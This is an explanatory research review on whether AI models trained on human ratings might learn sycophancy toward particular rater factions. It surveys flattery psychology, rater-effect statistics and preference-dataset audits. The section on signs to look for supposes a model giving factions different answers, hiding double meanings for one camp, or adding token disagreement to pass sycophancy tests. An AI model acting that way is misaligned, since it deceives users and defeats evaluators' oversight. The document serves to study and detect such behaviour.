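Tailoring a message to one audience is harder when another audience sees it too. In *Mixed Messages*, Fleming and Darley (1991) had high school students make videotapes in which they gave the location of a secret meeting or said which of two objects they preferred. Some tapes were truthful, some were misleading, and others had to convey a hidden message to certain viewers while giving the rest a believable but false impression. The researchers showed the tapes to the other students who had made tapes, the students' friends and parents, and a group of adult strangers. The intended viewers understood the hidden messages and the others missed them. The students achieved this mainly with hand signals and teenage slang.

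Van Boven, Kruger and colleagues (2000), in *When Social Worlds Collide*, tested whether people could also keep up two identities. Participants first met two other people separately, playing a studious nerd with one and a fun-loving party animal with the other. When all three met, the participants preserved both impressions. In a second study, participants communicated a secret word to one audience while hiding it from another. Participants did well at both tasks but overestimated how well they had done.

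The two meetings beforehand seem to have helped. *Establishing versus preserving impressions* (Nichols and Cottrell, 2015) found that people were better at preserving impressions they had already made than at creating two different ones in front of both audiences. Social anxiety made no difference.

These results complicate the argument that a shared audience keeps people honest. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, a manager's attempt to cater to two directors fails when both see everything, because each can tell what a project is. The teenagers avoided this problem by using signals that only some viewers understood. A chatbot could in principle do something similar with a phrase that one political camp recognises and the other does not notice. But the experimenters told participants to deceive or play a part, so the studies measure how well people can divide an audience, not how often they choose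 to. Fleming and Darley's senders also shared a private vocabulary with their friends. A model would share one with a faction of raters only if training or ordinary culture had supplied it.

### How bystanders judge flattery

Flattery persuades by pleasing its target, and bystanders don't feel that pleasure. A researcher writing in Fortune (2016) summarised the usual finding that people tend to like those who flatter them, while bystanders tend to dislike the flatterer. If this holds for AI answers, people outside the flattered faction should be better than its members at noticing a concession to it.

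Bystanders react most strongly when they see the flatterer treat someone else badly. In *The slime effect* (1998), Vonk described to participants a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. In the first two experiments, participants judged this person extremely dislikeable and slimy. A third experiment suggested that pleasant behaviour towards superiors made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates confirmed it. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999), Vonk had 129 people judge 20 kinds of behaviour. They rated likeable behaviour less extremely when it was directed at a superior, which fits the idea that they discounted it.

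In Vonk's fourth experiment, participants came to believe that a person had been nicer to superiors when this was not the case, apparently because they expected this pattern and remembered the evidence accordingly. A rater who already thinks that AI companies favour the other side might make the same mistake about a model's answers, so an accusation of favouritism is a reason to compare the answers but does not establish that the model favoured anyone.

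Observers also think less of the person who falls for flattery. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total. Observers tended to see leaders who did favours for flatterers as naive, and this consistently lowered their opinion of the leaders' competence. It also affected how fair they considered the organisation and how committed they felt to the leader. Unfamiliar leaders could seem warmer because the favour looked generous, but leaders the observers already knew generally did not. The researchers suggest that observers assume a capable leader would share their suspicion, and so read the favour as a failure to see through the flattery.

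An exception comes from politics. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti asked 63 Italian students to read a speech by a fictitious candidate for student representative. In some versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of the department he was addressing, which was either the participants' own or the philosophy department. Students liked the candidate best when he praised their own department and least when he praised nobody. Their ratings when he praised the philosophy students fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. A larger second experiment used university students and farmers as the audiences, to make the groups more distant. Overall, praise improved the candidate's standing with the group he addressed and with observers, and suspicion of his motives did not explain the results.

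These findings are compatible if bystanders object mainly to unequal treatment. Vonk's subject was unpleasant to subordinates, and the leaders in the experiments by Rogers and colleagues gave favours to flatterers, whereas praising philosophers or farmers left the other students no worse off. None of these experiments varied both the praise and the harm to others in a way that would settle whether this explanation is right. If it is, an answer that warmly praises conservatives might not bother liberals, and bystanders would notice favouritism only when an answer also misrepresented their own side or visibly gave them less.

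### Flattery and power at work

Studies of workplaces come closer to the situation of a model in training, because subordinates depend on repeated evaluations and the evaluators have interests of their own. Most are observational, however. The forum post on political skills also reports a 2003 meta-analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris of 23 studies on how people try to influence others at work. Ingratiation had a correlation of 0.23 with career success, nearly as high as the 0.26 for rational argument. Self-promotion (0.01) and assertiveness (−0.02) had almost none. Ingratiation is thus associated with about 5% of the variation in career success (0.23 squared).

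This seems to conflict with the negative average that Gordon found outside laboratories. The two reviews included different studies and measured different outcomes, and the correlation has several possible explanations. Flattery may help a career. People whose careers are going well may also have more reason to be pleasant to their bosses, or a boss who likes an employee may describe behaviour as friendly when it would seem servile in someone else.

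In *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, Wayne and Liden (1995) studied new pairs of supervisors and subordinates. Six weeks after each pair began working together, the researchers measured the subordinate's attempts to make a good impression, how much the supervisor liked the subordinate, and how similar the supervisor thought they were. They collected performance ratings after six months. Impression management had a significant indirect effect on the ratings, through liking and perceived similarity. Because the behaviour was measured first, the later ratings cannot have caused it, but an unmeasured quality such as tact could have produced both the behaviour and the good rating. The timing also doesn't show whether liking followed flattery, since Wayne and Liden measured both at six weeks.

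A supervisor who feels that an employee thinks as he or she does may rate the employee's work more highly, even though agreement isn't one of the criteria. Raters from a faction could likewise favour answers in which they recognise their own politics. Prendergast's yes-men conform because their pay depends on matching the boss, whereas in Wayne and Liden's account employees are rewarded because of how the boss feels about them.

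In their 2006 survey of managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 firms, Westphal and Stern found that managers who flattered, agreed with and did favours for their chief executive were more likely to get a seat on the board of another company where that executive was a director. They were also more likely to get a seat on boards to which the executive had only indirect ties. Ingratiation partly made up for the lack of an elite education or social background. Women, members of ethnic minorities and people from less privileged backgrounds had to ingratiate themselves more for the same chance of an appointment, which Westphal and Stern considered a subtle form of discrimination.

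Westphal and Stern next surveyed 760 outside directors for *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)* (2007). Outside directors are board members from outside the company whose job includes supervising its executives on behalf of shareholders. According to Emerald's summary, *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence*, directors gained further board seats much more through conformity, flattery and favours than by giving advice or monitoring executives, and those inclined to monitor were very unlikely to become prominent. According to another Emerald summary, the researchers concluded that the most efficient strategy was to ingratiate oneself with the directors who control appointments "while avoiding involvement in decision control". Westphal and Khanna (2003) had earlier found that directors who helped to limit a chief executive's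 power received fewer invitations to informal meetings and fewer requests for advice from directors at other firms.

Successful flatterers at this level are discreet. *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* (Stern and Westphal, 2010) used interviews with 42 directors to help identify tactics that the target was less likely to recognise as ingratiation. Kellogg Insight counts seven. "A person cannot be too obvious," Westphal told the Kellogg School of Management (2010). Some directors also worked on their own feelings. In research that the University of Michigan describes, their liking and admiration for high-status colleagues rose sharply just before meetings, and those colleagues rated them as very likeable. By then the admiration was at least partly real, so the colleagues had no false feeling to detect. Pinelli and colleagues found a related effect in the students whose memory of James shifted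 towards the view of the audience that had understood them.

Judges can also have political motives. Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia interviewed 60 executives at seven large companies for a 1987 article on employee appraisal. Many admitted that they deliberately gave inaccurate ratings. They inflated ratings to get someone a pay rise, avoid a confrontation or move a difficult employee to another department, and lowered them to punish a rebellious employee or encourage someone to leave. The interviews can't establish how common this is, because the executives were describing their own conduct and the researchers did not check their accounts against employees' actual work. They do show that managers can use ratings in office conflicts. Employees who try to please such a judge may learn as much about the conflict as about good work, which is a separate problem from raters' unintentional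 errors.

None of these workplace studies directly measured a concession to one coalition that harmed another. The 2007 survey comes closest, because shareholders want directors to monitor executives, and many of the people who control board appointments are executives themselves. But Westphal and Stern measured the effects on directors' careers, not what shareholders lost, and flattering a colleague is not the same as failing to supervise a company. A direct measurement would compare what one employee told each side of the same dispute and record what each side gained or lost. Vonk's slime experiments include this kind of contrast, but she wrote the behaviour into the descriptions to see how people would judge it, so the experiments don't show how often anyone behaves that way.

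### Signs to look for in a model

The research on people suggests six patterns one could look for, the first four in a model's answers and the last two in how people rate those answers.

| Pattern in people | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|
| People agree more with judges who have power over them | Concessions increase when cues point to an evaluator whose approval counts for more |
| Flattery is likelier when it has a good chance of working | Concessions are more common on questions where approval depends on opinion than where someone can check the answer |
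| A careful flatterer mixes agreement with small dissent | The model disputes minor details but gives way on the point the evaluator cares about |
| People tailor messages to separate audiences, and can hide signals in a shared one | Answers differ between factions but become balanced, or carry a double meaning, when both will read them |
| Flattery raises liking more than perceived competence | The favoured faction's ratings rise more for tone and helpfulness than for accuracy |
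| Observers are more suspicious than targets | Other factions notice a concession that the favoured faction accepts |

None of these patterns is enough on its own to show selective ingratiation. An employee may agree with a powerful manager because the manager is right, and a good teacher also criticises small mistakes while endorsing a sound argument. The patterns count towards selective ingratiation only if the answer also changes with the judge for no good reason.

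A model might take sides without showing all of these signs. Employees know who decides their pay, but a model usually sees only a user's question, not how much that user's approval counts in training. It could learn to agree with whoever is present, powerful or not. It would then show no special deference to power, even though it made unwarranted concessions to anyone whose opinions it could infer.

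Small disagreements may be missing from models' flattery for a different reason. People use them because a boss who hears only praise grows suspicious over time. Raters who judge isolated answers have no such history with the model, so they may rate plain agreement just as highly. If a developer began to penalise obvious flattery, training could reward token disagreement. The model might then look more independent on a simple test of sycophancy while still giving way on the questions that matter to its evaluators.

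A joint audience creates another difficulty. Human flatterers have faced a boss and a rival in the same room, and they know that contradicting themselves could hurt them. In training, a model seldom receives separate verdicts from two hostile factions on the same reply. If a prompt mentions both groups, the model may write a balanced answer only because the prompt seems to call for one. That answer would not show what the model tells each group alone. A model that had never learned that its answers might be compared could also give each faction its preferred answer in front of the other, with none of the concealment that Fleming and Darley's students managed.

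The signs can also appear for reasons unrelated to winning approval. Models learn from human writing, including respectful letters to employers and speeches adapted to their audiences. A model asked to reply to a chief executive may sound deferential because people usually do. Comparing the model before and after training on evaluators' approval would help distinguish these causes. Deference copied from human writing should already be present before that training, while a preference for particular evaluators that the training rewarded should grow as training continues.

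## How raters' own leanings enter their ratings

A score depends on the rater as well as on the answer, so two people can score the same answer differently even if neither misreads it. The part of the score that reflects the rater is called a rater effect. Psychologists have studied rater effects for more than a century, often in ratings of employees. Tests for favouritism in a model have to allow for these effects, because one faction may score the model higher than another does even when the model treats both alike.

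### Four common rater effects

Severity is a tendency to give low scores to everything, and leniency is its opposite. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that examiners for a test of German as a foreign language differed strongly in severity, although each was fairly consistent. Raters of AI output differ in the same way. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters' averages were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. All three rated the same output, so the differences came from the raters.

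A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression colours their scores for separate qualities. For example, a rater who enjoys a chatbot's friendly tone may also score it highly for accuracy without checking the facts. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) found that, in ratings of 22,420 managers, one rater's scores for different skills correlated at 0.81 on average, while two raters' scores for the same skill correlated at only 0.21. If the high correlation came from some managers being good at everything, two raters' scores for different skills should also correlate strongly, but they correlated at 0.15. A halo effect could hide one of the signs of flattery described earlier, because a pleasing tone would raise the scores for accuracy too.

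Supervisors may rate employees more favorably because they like them or because they have something in common. A supervisor might overlook missed deadlines by an employee whose company they enjoy, or be impressed by one who went to the same university. Wayne and Liden's study of new supervisors is consistent with both effects. Among raters of AI systems, individual tastes in a chatbot's jokes should largely cancel out across a large panel, but a political preference that many raters share will not.

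However, knowing a rater's politics isn't enough to predict their ratings. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, a 2026 study of comments about COVID-19 vaccination, Democratic, Republican and independent raters differed significantly in how they classified a comment's subject, but not in their judgments of whether the writer had been vaccinated or regretted it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among annotators, warns that group identity does not uniformly predict individual ratings. It also links leniency to personality, particularly agreeableness and conscientiousness.

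### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

The best-known estimate of how much ratings reflect the rater comes from *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000). They analysed two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Each rater's own tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one set and 53% in the other. The manager's performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

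Such studies have no independent measure of how well anyone did the job, so "performance" means whatever different raters' scores have in common. The individual rater's share is whatever one rater's scores have in common with each other but not with other raters' scores. It can include severity, halo effects and liking, but also knowledge that only this rater has.

Scullen and colleagues found that belonging to a group, such as bosses or subordinates, made little difference to ratings. If the same were true of AI evaluators, disagreement would be mostly personal and factions would matter little. Hoffman and colleagues disputed the finding. They analysed the ratings of the 22,420 managers along with an older set covering 2,350, and attributed 55% of the variance to individual raters and 22% to views shared by raters in the same group. They put the group's share in Scullen's 2000 study at about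 8%. They attributed the difference to Scullen's statistical method, which tends to count shared opinions as part of the manager's performance when the groups' views are strong and overlap. The overlap was considerable, with bosses' shared views correlating at 0.86 with those of peers and 0.55 with those of subordinates.

Averaging ratings from one group gives the group's shared view more relative weight, because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel. On Hoffman and colleagues' figures, averaging ten such raters' scores for the same manager would shrink the variance due to individual raters from 55 units to 5.5, while the variance due to the group would stay at 22. A developer who recruits more raters from the same faction would therefore measure that faction's opinion more precisely but would not remove its leanings from the ratings.

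Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues pointed out in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that Hoffman's analysis labelled each manager's raters "rater 1" and "rater 2" without identifying them, so it couldn't track a person who had rated several managers. Jackson and colleagues tracked individual raters in data on 392 and 342 managers in Britain. After they averaged the scores over related questions, and in some analyses over raters too, group effects explained 31–58% of the variance and individual rater effects only 4–17%.

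Part of that group effect was a difference in severity. In the data on the 392 managers, before averaging, 20.6% of the variance came from some groups scoring everyone higher than other groups did, and another 19.2% came from groups holding different views of particular managers. In *Same as it ever was*, Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024) objected that the difference in severity shouldn't count as a difference between managers, because it can't change their ranking if every group rates all of them. They recalculated that 52.5% of the variance between managers was consistent across raters and questions, or 67.7% if only disagreement between raters counted as error. Both figures include opinions that only one group holds, so raters can be highly consistent and still form a faction.

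Supervisors' ratings alone show a similar pattern. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and put the correlation between two supervisors' ratings at 0.65, compared with the usual earlier estimate of 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, reanalysed the supervisors' ratings from the British data and attributed more than 49% of the variance to raters. They argue that some of this variance is useful information, because one supervisor may know how an employee deals with clients while another sees the same person managing deliveries. Lance and his co-authors (2008) similarly suggest that researchers had mistaken the different perspectives of groups of raters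 for bias.

These percentages are a poor guide to the size of rater effects in AI training, because colleagues rating a manager see different parts of the manager's work over months, while two raters of one chatbot answer read the same text, often with the same written guidelines. Raters may still know different things, so a difference between factions isn't automatically a bias. For example, a physician who marks down an answer that laypeople like may have noticed a dangerous error.

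### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalizability theory separates these influences. In its simplest form, every rater scores every ratee, and each score X is a sum:

X = μ + m + r + mr

When the ratees are AI models, the terms have these meanings:

- μ is the average score over all models and raters.
- m is how far the raters as a whole place this model above or below that average.
- r is how much higher or lower this rater scores models in general.
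- mr is what remains, namely this rater's particular opinion of this model, mixed with chance.

Suppose the overall average is 3, a model usually scores 0.5 above that average, and a strict rater usually scores 0.4 below it. The rater's expected score for the model is 3.1. If the rater gives 4.1, the extra 1.0 is attributed to the model-rater interaction, mr. One high score could be an accident, but a rater who scores the model higher than expected on many prompts probably favors its answers.

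If the terms are independent, the variance of the scores splits in the same way:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(r) + σ²(mr)

Wang, Myeong and Oswald's *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* describes the same split for job ratings, for which Foster and colleagues put the ratee's share at 20–30%. Rater effects can also be very small. In one set of test scores analysed in Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, the estimated variance was 0.298 for the people tested and 0.003 for the raters. Differences in how a person did from one task to another mattered much more, with a variance of 0.493. The equivalent for a model would be doing well on some prompts and badly on others.

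In the emoji study, the raters' particular opinions outweighed any differences between the models. A conventional analysis, which treated the three raters as the only people whose opinions mattered, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 possible pairings of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample of possible raters, none of the differences was significant, because the models' averages varied less than expected given the raters' disagreements about the models. Depending on which rater was removed, Claude 3 Haiku could move from third place to first or to last.

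Much of the disagreement seems to have been about length, but the raters also differed on emojis. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.329 points and another's by 0.085, while the third rater showed no clear preference. A model that used more emojis would have gained most from the first rater, even without knowing who was judging.

The theory also shows how many raters a study needs. The reliability of a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

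G = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mr)/R + σ²(mp)/P + σ²(mpr)/(PR))

where R is the number of raters, P is the number of prompts, mp is the model's particular success on a prompt, and mpr is whatever remains. Adding prompts shrinks the last two terms in the denominator but leaves σ²(mr)/R unchanged. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated a reliability of 0.336 for their study. They would need 27 raters to reach the conventional standard of 0.8, and with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be optimistic, since the usual estimate of σ²(m) from their results would be zero.

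### Measuring severity and unequal treatment

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a severity on the same scale as the quality of the thing rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it in this form:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here P(k) is the probability that the rater chooses category k, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the category below. The quality of the answer is θ, and δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the question or criterion. The rater's severity is α, and τ(k) is the extra difficulty of moving up to category k. The model can be used for ratings of people or texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to human and AI ratings of summaries.

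Severity is measured in logits, the natural logarithms of odds. One extra logit of severity divides a rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories by about 2.7. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the model to five people's safety ratings of 100 conversations with a chatbot. Higher categories meant more harm, so the most "severe" rater reported the least harm. Severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66, a gap of 2.49 logits, which changes the odds by a factor of 12. Where the most lenient rater was equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring categories, the most severe would choose the higher one only about 8% of the time.

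Automated graders have leanings too. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate social media comments for hate speech and compared their ratings with those of human raters. The models differed from the human raters in how severely they rated comments and in how their ratings varied with the group a comment targeted.

A single severity figure can't describe a rater who is strict only about certain things. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that one of six people labelling TikTok comments called 37% of them anti-immigrant, while the others' rates ranged from 16% to 29%. This person's rate was 40 percentage points higher than the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but within a few points of theirs on clear-cut comments.

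An extra term, γ, can capture such differences:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k) + γ

The interaction term's value depends on the combination of rater and ratee, or of rater group and type of ratee. Researchers call the pattern it measures differential rater functioning. According to Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, the software first estimates the ordinary terms and holds them fixed. It then subtracts the scores they predict from the actual scores and looks for combinations where the differences are consistently positive or negative.

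Suppose conservatives and liberals rate the same answers from several models. Based on the quality of one model's answers and each rater's severity, the equation predicts an average rating of 3.4 from conservatives and 3.2 from liberals, but the actual averages are 3.9 and 2.7. Conservatives therefore like this model's answers more than their general leniency would explain, and liberals like them less. The analysis cannot show whether conservatives are overrating the model, liberals are underrating it, or both, because it estimates quality from the two groups' combined ratings.

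### Three causes of a gap between factions

Suppose each faction rates only the answers its own members received from a model, and faction A gives an average of 8 out of 10 while faction B gives 6. B may be stricter, the factions may have different tastes, or the model may have given them different answers. The invented numbers below show how both factions would rate each set of answers in these three cases. The last column adds answers from a second model with a different style.

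| Cause of the gap | Answers given to A | Answers given to B | Second model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is stricter | A: 8, B: 6 | A: 8, B: 6 | A: 7, B: 5 |
| Tastes differ | A: 8, B: 6 | A: 8, B: 6 | A: 6, B: 8 |
| The model gave A better answers | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 6, B: 6 | A: 7, B: 7 |

In every row, A gives its own answers 8 and B gives its own answers 6. A researcher who has only those two numbers can't tell the rows apart, because

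gap = difference in leniency + difference in taste + difference in the answers' quality

and many combinations of the three add up to 2. A thousand more raters from each faction would measure the gap more precisely but leave the causes just as uncertain. Statistical software has the same limitation. CRAN's *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, the guide to a program for fitting the Rasch model, explains that the ratings must be linked through common items and people. The program stops if the data can't separate the effects.

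Having the factions rate each other's answers would reveal the case in the bottom row, where both prefer the answers A received. To distinguish the other two cases, the factions must also rate the second model. If B is stricter, it marks that model down as well, but if B has different tastes, it prefers that model. A crossed panel, in which every faction rates every answer, makes these comparisons possible. It needs several raters from each faction, because Jackson and colleagues' work on managers shows that a lone rater's quirks can't be distinguished from the group's view.

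Asking raters to choose between two answers removes the effect of severity, since a strict rater marks both down equally, but the other two causes remain. If A's members choose a model's answer over a competitor's more often than B's members do, the two factions may have different tastes, or A's members may have seen better answers from the model. Audits of AI preference data face this ambiguity whenever the factions rated different conversations.

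In selective ingratiation, the factions usually receive different answers and also have different tastes. Suppose the model tells faction A what it wants to hear, and A rates those answers 8 while faction B rates them 4. The model gives B balanced answers, which both factions rate 6. The factions' ratings of the answers they received are again 8 and 6, and only B's rating of A's answers shows that the model pleased A in a way that B objects to. That 4 still doesn't prove favouritism, because A's answers could be accurate and unwelcome to B.

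## What preference data reward, and for which raters

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether people reward models for agreeing with users. As they describe in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), they took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

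P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer 1 has more of a feature, −1 if answer 2 does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices, and σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of a separate set of choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with one advantage and no other difference would be chosen at most about 56% of the time. Raters rewarded truthfulness, and they also rewarded answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Such matching was always among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis.

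This was early evidence that preference data encourage agreement, but it has two gaps. GPT-4 labeled whether each answer agreed with the user, not whether the user was right. The regression also had no terms for raters, because HH-RLHF doesn't record who made each choice. If agreement wins 56% of the time, every rater may slightly prefer it. It may also be that 30% of raters pick the agreeable answer 70% of the time and the rest have no preference, and only this second case would suggest a faction.

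### An audit that asks whether agreement was warranted

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) addressed the first gap in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which Meta collected from raters in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each claim by the user was valid, invalid, contested or something else. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. On a sample of 299 examples, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time about whether agreement was inappropriate.

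The audit covered 41,783 graded instances. Its main measure is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

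Ties are common enough in Community Alignment to limit how large its gap could be, but they do not fully explain why it differs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both of those datasets, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so it matters whether the user's claim is valid. The gaps for three kinds of claim show how much the datasets differ.

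| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most where it was least appropriate, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that resisted the user. Across all claims, raters only weakly preferred inappropriate agreement. Preferred answers were more likely than the alternatives to contain it, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Raters thus seem to have disliked inappropriate challenges at least as much as they liked inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee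 and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

Raters usually preferred agreement more strongly when the user sounded defensive or eager for validation. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on valid claims was +21.8% for these users and +13.4% for users who seemed open to criticism. A reward model can detect this tone in a prompt, so it could learn when raters are most likely to prefer agreement.

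Two other AI graders also found a positive overall gap in each dataset, but the results for the small categories warrant some caution. On individual pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54–61% of the time.

### Why the datasets might disagree

Differences in who rates, and under what instructions, could explain much of the contrast. Chatbot Arena voters choose between answers to their own questions, so someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister has a personal reason to prefer the answer that takes their side. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's raters wrote some of their own prompts but also judged answers to ready-made ones, which gave them less reason to feel defensive. The pattern fits Shapira and colleagues'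 conjecture that sycophancy is more likely when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies.

The instructions also differed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), told raters to rely only on their own opinions and disregard what the company might value. They also asked raters to discuss something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this led raters to think more about values, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters may simply have picked what they liked. This explanation is plausible, but asking people for their own opinions could just as easily encourage them to reward responses that agree with them.

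The audit can't separate these explanations from other differences between the datasets. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, while Community Alignment's answers all came from one model, usually instructed to give answers representing diverse values. About 30% of the Community Alignment examples involved morals or relationships, compared with 18% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Some categories may also contain different kinds of claims in different datasets. An "invalid moral claim" could be an excuse for cheating in one and an unfair complaint about a neighbour in another.

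Restricting Community Alignment to English left a gap of only +0.7%, so the other languages don't explain why it is small. Its American raters favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points but disfavoured agreement with users' contested beliefs about themselves by 14.2 points. The 10.1-point figure comes from only 375 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 7 points either way, but it is still a reason to doubt that Community Alignment's raters were simply immune to flattery.

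An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to judge the same pairs of answers under different instructions, with some judging replies to their own prompts and others judging replies to a stranger's. Even then, the results would describe only the labels, not a model trained on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on the preference data, so they can't say whether these labels caused the increase in inappropriate agreement they found when they gave models a user's profile.

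### Datasets that record who the raters are

These gaps don't measure differences between factions, because the audit pooled the raters within each dataset. Finding factions requires data that link each choice to a person and some facts about that person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides such data for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants reported their age, education, ethnicity, religion and country, and described their values in their own words. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 100.

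PRISM could reveal religious or national factions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" When Kirk and colleagues compared conversations on the same subject, they found that people's preferences still differed. Model rankings also varied with the raters, with one model ranking four places lower among Americans than overall and another seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

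Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. They took the model that the sample rated highest on average and looked at how other Americans had rated it. A sample of white Americans generally chose a model that the whole population rated more highly than one chosen by a representative sample, but non-white Americans were worse off with it. An average over all users wouldn't show this harm. The simulation compared finished models, so it doesn't show that any of them adapted its answers to a group.

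PRISM is less useful for studying political factions. Its basic demographic questions don't include party, and because participants rated answers to their own prompts, a gap between two factions' scores could have any of the three causes described earlier. The sample is also mostly white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another international dataset, criticises PRISM for its Western tilt and lack of diverse values.

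Community Alignment fixes some of these problems. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and records the raters' political orientation. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can compare how different groups judged the same text. But Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote the ready-made prompts to avoid politics. Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, but then usually only one person judged the answers. The dataset therefore probably contains few shared political prompts, where partisan disagreement would be easiest to see.

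Raters can reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, but the 21 models they tested nearly always leaned secular in English. A set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. They addressed this by asking the model for four answers that represented diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%.

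They then tested whether models could learn to prefer traditional values from training on PRISM's prompts. An AI judge played a rater who always chose the more traditional answer. After training on PRISM's original answers, models produced the more traditional reply in 53–59% of comparisons with their earlier versions, where 50% would mean no change. After training on deliberately varied answers, the figure was 70–83%. Factions can therefore seem to agree in a dataset only because the answers they compared didn't differ on the values that divide them.

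### How Republicans and Democrats judge the same answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall came closer to a crossed panel in 2025 by having Republicans and Democrats judge the same models' answers to the same political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers by 24 models to 30 questions on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

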